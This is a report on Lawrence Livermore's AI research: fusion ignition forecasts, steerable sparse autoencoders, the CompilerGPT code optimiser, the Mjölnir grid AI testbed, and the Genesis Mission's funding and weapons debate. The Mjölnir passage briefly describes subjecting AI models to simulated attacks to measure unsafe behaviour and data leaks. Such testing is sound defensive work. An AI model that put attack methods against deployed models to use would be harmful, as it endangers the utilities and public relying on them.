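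The published probabilities differ. LLNL gives 50.2% for the December shot and 17.3% for the August 2021 shot, while Kustowski and colleagues give 48% and 7%. Livermore's 2025 paper in *Science* put the chance of ignition at 74%, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. LLNL (2025) describes the work in *Science* as a prediction made days before the shot, but LLNL had earlier reported that the leaders saw a figure just over 50%. The 74% may come from a later version of the model.

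One success can't settle which figure was better. A 74% forecast gave success only about 1.5 times the probability that a 50% forecast did. The predicted energy is stronger evidence. The team expected two to three times the 2021 record of 1.35 megajoules, and the shot produced 2.3 times that record. Kustowski and colleagues also report that later shots with the same laser energy matched their predictions.

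This was mainly the fusion program's achievement. Bremer, from CASC, and Rushil Anirudh, another Δ-UQ author, were on the team, and Jayaraman Thiagarajan helps explain the forecast in LLNL's *Data science meets fusion (VIDEO)*. But neither LLNL's account nor the slides by Kustowski and colleagues mention Δ-UQ. The uncertainty in the method they describe came from the repeated shots and the Bayesian analysis, without anchors.

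### Finding features that people can name and use

An uncertainty estimate can show an inspector that a prediction is doubtful, but not what the network responded to in the scan. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for finding that out. They convert the numbers at one layer of a network into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature matches something a person can name, such as fur or whiskers.

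Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, checked how often this works. Four of the six authors were at CASC and two at the University of California, San Diego. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and gave each feature two scores.

The interpretability score measures how well a feature matches a concept. The software runs many images through the network and records how strongly the feature responds to each. It also uses a CLIP model to rate how well each image fits each of 1,197 concepts. The concept whose ratings best match the feature's responses becomes the feature's label, and the score is how closely the two match.

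To compute the steerability score, the researchers turned a feature up to a high value and asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to describe a blank white image in one word. The score is the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the feature's label. With a feature labeled "dishwasher" turned up, LLaVA answered "dishwasher", but with one labeled "rubble" turned up, it answered "shadow".

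Only 18.84% of the features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, while 36.26% scored below average on both. The rest were above average on only one. The 18.84% figure depends partly on the cutoff, and rose to 29% when the steerability cutoff was based on CLIP's original neurons instead. About 39% of features were above average in interpretability and 44% in steerability, so if the two scores were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both, and the actual share is barely higher. Knowing that a feature has a clear label therefore barely helps predict whether someone can use it to control the model.

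The autoencoder also had no feature for 27% of the concepts on one ImageNet-based list and 45% of those on another, even though it was trained on ImageNet.

### Adding the concepts a user wants

In the team's alternative, the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder, the software first adds up each feature's two scores, keeps the best 30,000 features and deletes the rest. The user then lists concepts, and the software creates a feature for each one that the remaining features don't cover. A materials scientist might list "pore" and "hairline crack". In the experiments, the list came from earlier research on ImageNet and brought the total to about 32,000 features.

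Training changes only the new features and has three objectives:

- Reconstruction: the old and new features together should reproduce the network's original activity, including what the deleted features used to supply.
- Interpretability: each new feature should respond to the images that fit its concept. A small CLIP model supplies the ratings, so nobody has to label images by hand.
- Steerability: the software passes the reconstructed activity back through the part that detects concepts, which should find the same concepts again. This trains the new features to leave a recognizable trace when someone turns them up.

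Across three models, interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. The steerability gain ranged from 2.1% for UnCLIP, an image generator, to 27.5% for one version of LLaVA.

Much of the improvement comes from deleting features, because the scores are averages over all features and removing the worst ones raises them. In the LLaVA version with the largest gain, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244, but the 30,000 old features that survived already averaged 0.238. The new features scored higher, at 0.323, but were somewhat less steerable than the surviving ones. Their main benefits are that they cover concepts the user asked for and make up for the deleted features. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 73.8% with the reconstructed activity, almost the same as the 74.1% with the full autoencoder.

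Neither score shows how a model reaches an answer. A feature can respond to pictures of dogs without the model using it to recognize dogs. Turning the feature up on a blank image shows that it can change the output, but in normal use its value may never get that high, and thousands of other features also affect the result. A feature's effect also depends on the model. Among 1,329 concepts that the researchers tested in both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the correlation between the two steerability scores was only 0.06, although the two models also read images with different versions of CLIP.

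Features without clear labels may matter more to the network than their scores suggest. When Kulkarni and colleagues switched off features one at a time, those that scored low on both measures affected the reconstruction about four times as much, on average, as those that scored high on both. The new features have to make up for that loss, so one labeled "trees" may also carry information unrelated to trees, which someone reading only the labels could miss.

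The team has begun testing the approach on Evo 2, a foundation model for genomics. According to LLNL's *CASC Newsletter*, existing sparse autoencoders find broad categories in it, such as genes and the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, but struggle with the finer details of function that biologists often need. Again, only a small fraction of features scored high on both measures. These results are preliminary, and the newsletter gives no percentages. The researchers are now adding biological concepts to see whether they help as the image concepts did, and plan to trace how features in different layers of a model work together.

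## How is the research tied to the Laboratory's use of AI, to DOE programs and to AI companies?

Some CASC researchers get useful work out of LLMs they don't fully trust by having them write code, because programmers can check much of that code in minutes by running it. Biologists may need a laboratory experiment to check a prediction from Evo 2.

### Letting a compiler check the LLM

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor and tries to make it faster along the way. It can also produce a report on the improvements it couldn't make, for example because it couldn't rule out that two variables share the same memory. Few programmers know enough about compilers to act on these reports. CASC's Peter Pirkelbauer and Chunhua Liao built CompilerGPT to hand the job to an LLM. LLNL describes how it works:

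1. The software compiles the original program, tests it and measures how fast it runs.
2. It sends the LLM the code, the compiler's report and the timing.
3. The LLM picks the most important problem in the report and rewrites the code.
4. The software compiles and tests the new version. If either step fails, it sends the error messages back and the LLM tries again.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the software summarizes its findings.

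Pirkelbauer and Liao tried this on five programs with two compilers and two LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They allowed six rounds and repeated each experiment five times. A 25-line program that computes running totals improved the most, running 6.5 times as fast after Claude rewrote it. A simple program for multiplying matrices ran 3.1 times as fast, and one for Smith-Waterman, a method for comparing DNA or protein sequences, ran 1.4 times as fast. Two NASA benchmarks, of 332 and 422 lines, ran only about 10% faster. Each run took between 4 and 23 minutes and cost at most $1.31.

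The longest programs gained least, which is discouraging for a laboratory whose simulation codes are far longer than 422 lines. The matrix program was also deliberately naive, so there was a lot to improve. Still, a 10% gain would cut a ten-hour job to about nine hours, which is cheap at $1.31. These two LLMs were the leading models of spring 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

How much users can trust the new code depends on the tests. A test can easily confirm that the running totals of 3, 1 and 4 are 3, 4 and 8. But if the LLM removes a safeguard that stops two processor cores from updating the same total at once, the program might pass that test a hundred times and then output 7 instead of 8. Users currently have to write the tests, choose which part of the code to improve and interpret the results. Pirkelbauer and Liao want a later version to generate the tests itself, which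 would save a lot of work, but an LLM that misreads a program could build the same mistake into its test.

Liao had earlier worked on LM4HPC, a 2023 framework for applying language models to supercomputer programs. Its tasks included finding loops that can safely run in parallel, so it dealt more with analyzing code than rewriting it.

Elsewhere at the Laboratory, a team has built AI agents that install, run and troubleshoot supercomputer programs while people check their work, according to LLNL. Another team, led by Brian Giera, has built a system similar to the crack detector in the workshop example. Its cameras photograph a 3D-printed part after each layer, and software measures the printed lines. The team demonstrated it on a part too large for an ordinary CT scanner. Such a system is most useful for parts that large, but nobody can check its measurements by putting the finished part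 in the scanner.

The Laboratory also builds tools for training networks, including LBANN, a deep learning toolkit for supercomputers. CASC's Jae-Seung Yeom contributed to LBANN. In 2020 the Laboratory connected a very large AI chip from Cerebras to its Lassen supercomputer and installed a system from SambaNova, another AI hardware maker, so that networks could run alongside simulations.

### A testbed for the power grid

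In April 2026, the Laboratory and DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which tests AI models that help run the electricity grid. Edwards (2026) explains in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* that utilities, technology companies and researchers can upload a model and put it through simulated attacks. The platform estimates how likely the model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, leak sensitive data, or perform worse when part of the system fails or an intruder takes it over. Users can then compare models before deciding which to deploy.

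If a utility uses a model to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, an attacker who controls a few hundred smart meters could report false readings, and the utility might then schedule too little power. Testing the model's accuracy on ordinary data wouldn't reveal this weakness.

A good score in such a test covers only the attacks that the testers tried, so it isn't a certificate. The testbed overlaps heavily in subject with CASC's research on attacks and is the most natural place for that research to reach outside users. But Edwards doesn't say which Livermore group built it or whether it uses CASC's methods, and reports no results for any model.

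### From town halls to FASST

DOE's current AI program grew out of a series of town hall meetings in 2019, where more than 1,000 scientists discussed what AI could do for research. The national laboratories held another round of workshops in 2022, which led to a 2023 report on AI for science, energy and security. Livermore was already working on two of the report's six themes, surrogate models and AI for programming.

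In July 2024, DOE proposed a national program called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). It had four parts: preparing scientific data for AI, building computers, developing safe and trustworthy models, and applying them. CASC's research on trustworthy AI would clearly have fit in the third part. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress never passed it.

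In late 2024, DOE's offices for science, nuclear security and intelligence, among others, submitted 134 ideas for large AI projects. Slides from LLNL (2026) show that reviewers cut these to 33 topics, nine of them from NNSA, and then merged overlapping topics into 26 areas. These areas became the 26 official challenges of the Genesis Mission, FASST's successor.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. DOE leads it, and all 17 DOE national laboratories take part. Its goal, according to DOE's *Genesis Mission* site, is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade by connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data in one platform. Teams work on the mission's challenges, and what they build is supposed to become part of the platform.

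*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported the first awards, which totaled $320 million in December 2025 and went mostly to national laboratories. DOE published the mission's scientific challenges on February 12, 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*), and in March it invited teams to compete for $293 million. In July it chose 278 Phase I projects involving nearly 350 institutions, mostly to find out which ideas are worth pursuing. In October, DOE added 12 Phase II awards, which average about $13 million each, and six more Phase I projects. It put the first year's total at 297.

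DOE's vocabulary changed between the two announcements. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (DOE, July 2026) refers to "AI-driven" discovery, while *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (DOE, October 2026) usually uses "Super Intelligence (SI)". The kind of project hadn't changed. One is still named "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization", and DOE describes it as an SI platform for managing geothermal reservoirs. The new term shouldn't be read as a claim that these systems outperform people in general.

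### Livermore's part

Livermore fusion physicist Brian Spears was technical director of Genesis by December 2025, according to Pleasanton Weekly's *What's cooking at the Livermore Lab* (2025). His talk abstract, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), lists affiliations with both NNSA and the Laboratory.

The Laboratory leads 10 of the Phase I projects chosen in July and contributes to 19 others. According to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, Los Alamos, the other laboratory that designs the nuclear parts of warheads, leads seven. DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore Lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026) briefly describes all 10, which include manufacturing high-precision targets for fusion experiments, predicting defects in materials for computers, designing proteins that bind metals, and improving models of clouds and turbulence.

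CASC's Yeom leads one of them, "Characterizing the Performance of HPC Workloads from Binary Executables", according to LLNL's profile *Jae-Seung Yeom*. (HPC stands for high-performance computing.) A binary executable is a compiled program, which consists only of instructions for the processor. If a model could estimate a program's performance from these instructions, a computing center could plan for programs whose source code it doesn't have. The project is closer to CompilerGPT than to CASC's research on trust.

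Only one of the ten descriptions mentions anything like that research. That project will use "uncertainty-aware" AI to study the history of the universe with data from the Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile. The other nine teams may well estimate uncertainty too, since a one-line description leaves out most of a project. But none of the ten projects has testing or explaining AI models as its stated purpose.

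Genesis also includes some of the Laboratory's weapons work. Aires Tide, a joint project of Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia National Laboratories and the Kansas City National Security Campus, is trying out new ways to design flight test vehicles. Livermore uses AI to optimize the payload, and it calls the project an early example of Genesis in practice.

CASC's influence on these programs is easier to see in the Laboratory's leadership than in the programs' methods. Peer-Timo Bremer, who helped develop Δ-UQ, directs the AI Innovation Incubator, which coordinates the Laboratory's AI work along with the Data Science Institute. Lori Diachin, a former CASC director, is now principal deputy for Computing at the Laboratory. In LLNL's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*, about a podcast on Genesis, she sees "tremendous opportunity" and "some tremendous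 risk" in bringing AI into large-scale science. Both know the research and are in a position to recommend it, but that doesn't show that a Genesis team uses anchoring, certificates or concept bottlenecks.

### Working with AI companies

The Laboratory set up the AI Innovation Incubator in 2021 to work with companies on AI for applied science. At first the companies mostly supplied hardware and software. Since 2025 the Laboratory has also relied on them for LLMs.

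In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were to share it. A month later, Livermore was one of nine laboratories in the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", a one-day event where scientists tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that the Laboratory would make Claude available to its whole staff of about 10,000.

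Genesis has brought in many more companies. DOE signed agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, and the mission's website also lists OpenAI's government division as a collaborator. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, puts the industry commitments at $2.5 billion. Much of that is non-cash, including computing time, access to models and tokens (the units companies use to meter LLM use), so the total depends on how the companies price their own services.

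Using company models limits which methods CASC's researchers can apply. Anyone with an account can ask an LLM the same question in two wordings and compare the answers, and zeroth-order attacks also need only a model's outputs. A sparse autoencoder needs the numbers inside the model, and anchoring normally means training the network in a particular way. Researchers can do both with a model whose weights they can download, but usually not with one a company runs on its own servers. Kowshik Thopalli's team, which developed the concept bottleneck method, is looking into how its ideas might extend to proprietary models and AI agents. CompilerGPT avoids this limit because its checks apply to the code, whichever company's LLM wrote it.

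### Is Genesis a science program or a weapons program?

Scoles (2026) argues in *Trump's Genesis Mission is putting AI to work on nuclear weapons* that DOE promotes Genesis as science while seven of its 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Several of the seven are protective, such as detecting a radiological attack or tracing where seized nuclear material came from. Others directly support the arsenal, such as one in which DOE wants to use AI to search its archive of old weapons tests and classified experiments.

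DOE headquarters, Livermore and Los Alamos didn't respond to Scoles's requests for comment. But DOE had listed national security among the mission's goals from the beginning, in the launch statement that Los Alamos National Laboratory also published. Spears is open about it too, and includes in the mission's purpose the ability to counter new threats faster than US adversaries can. Scoles has a stronger case about emphasis than about concealment. Nor did the weapons share grow after the executive order: NNSA supplied nine of the 33 topics that reviewers kept from 2024, or 27%, and seven of 26 is also 27%. (The seven challenges Scoles counts may not match the NNSA topics exactly.)

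None of this involves giving AI control over a nuclear launch. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Scoles that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants that.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that monitors the Laboratory, makes the broader criticism that most of the Laboratory's AI work must be related to weapons, because about 89% of its requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. That doesn't quite follow, because the share for the whole budget may not hold for any one kind of research, and the ten Genesis projects are mostly civilian science. But weapons funding does indirectly pay for much of CASC's research on adversarial examples and uncertainty, because the Laboratory raises LDRD money through a charge on its programs, most of which are weapons programs.

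The Center for Global Security Research, a separate think tank at Livermore, studies policy questions such as how military AI might affect deterrence. It doesn't build or test the models that CASC studies.

### Where the money comes from

Other critics worry that Genesis might displace other federal research. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reported complaints that the administration's research goals are hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

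There have also been reports that DOE is diverting research money to Genesis. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, disputed them in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He has been asking Congress for new money, and told Wilkinson that funding limits what the mission can achieve.

Both chambers of Congress have rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million across three DOE offices. The two figures cover different parts of the budget, but the cap is still well below what the administration wanted. In late November 2026, DOE and its laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. If Genesis grows while DOE's total budget stays flat, the extra money has to come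 from other agencies, companies or DOE's other research. Gil's denial will be easier to judge once Congress passes a full budget that shows how much is left for the other research programs.
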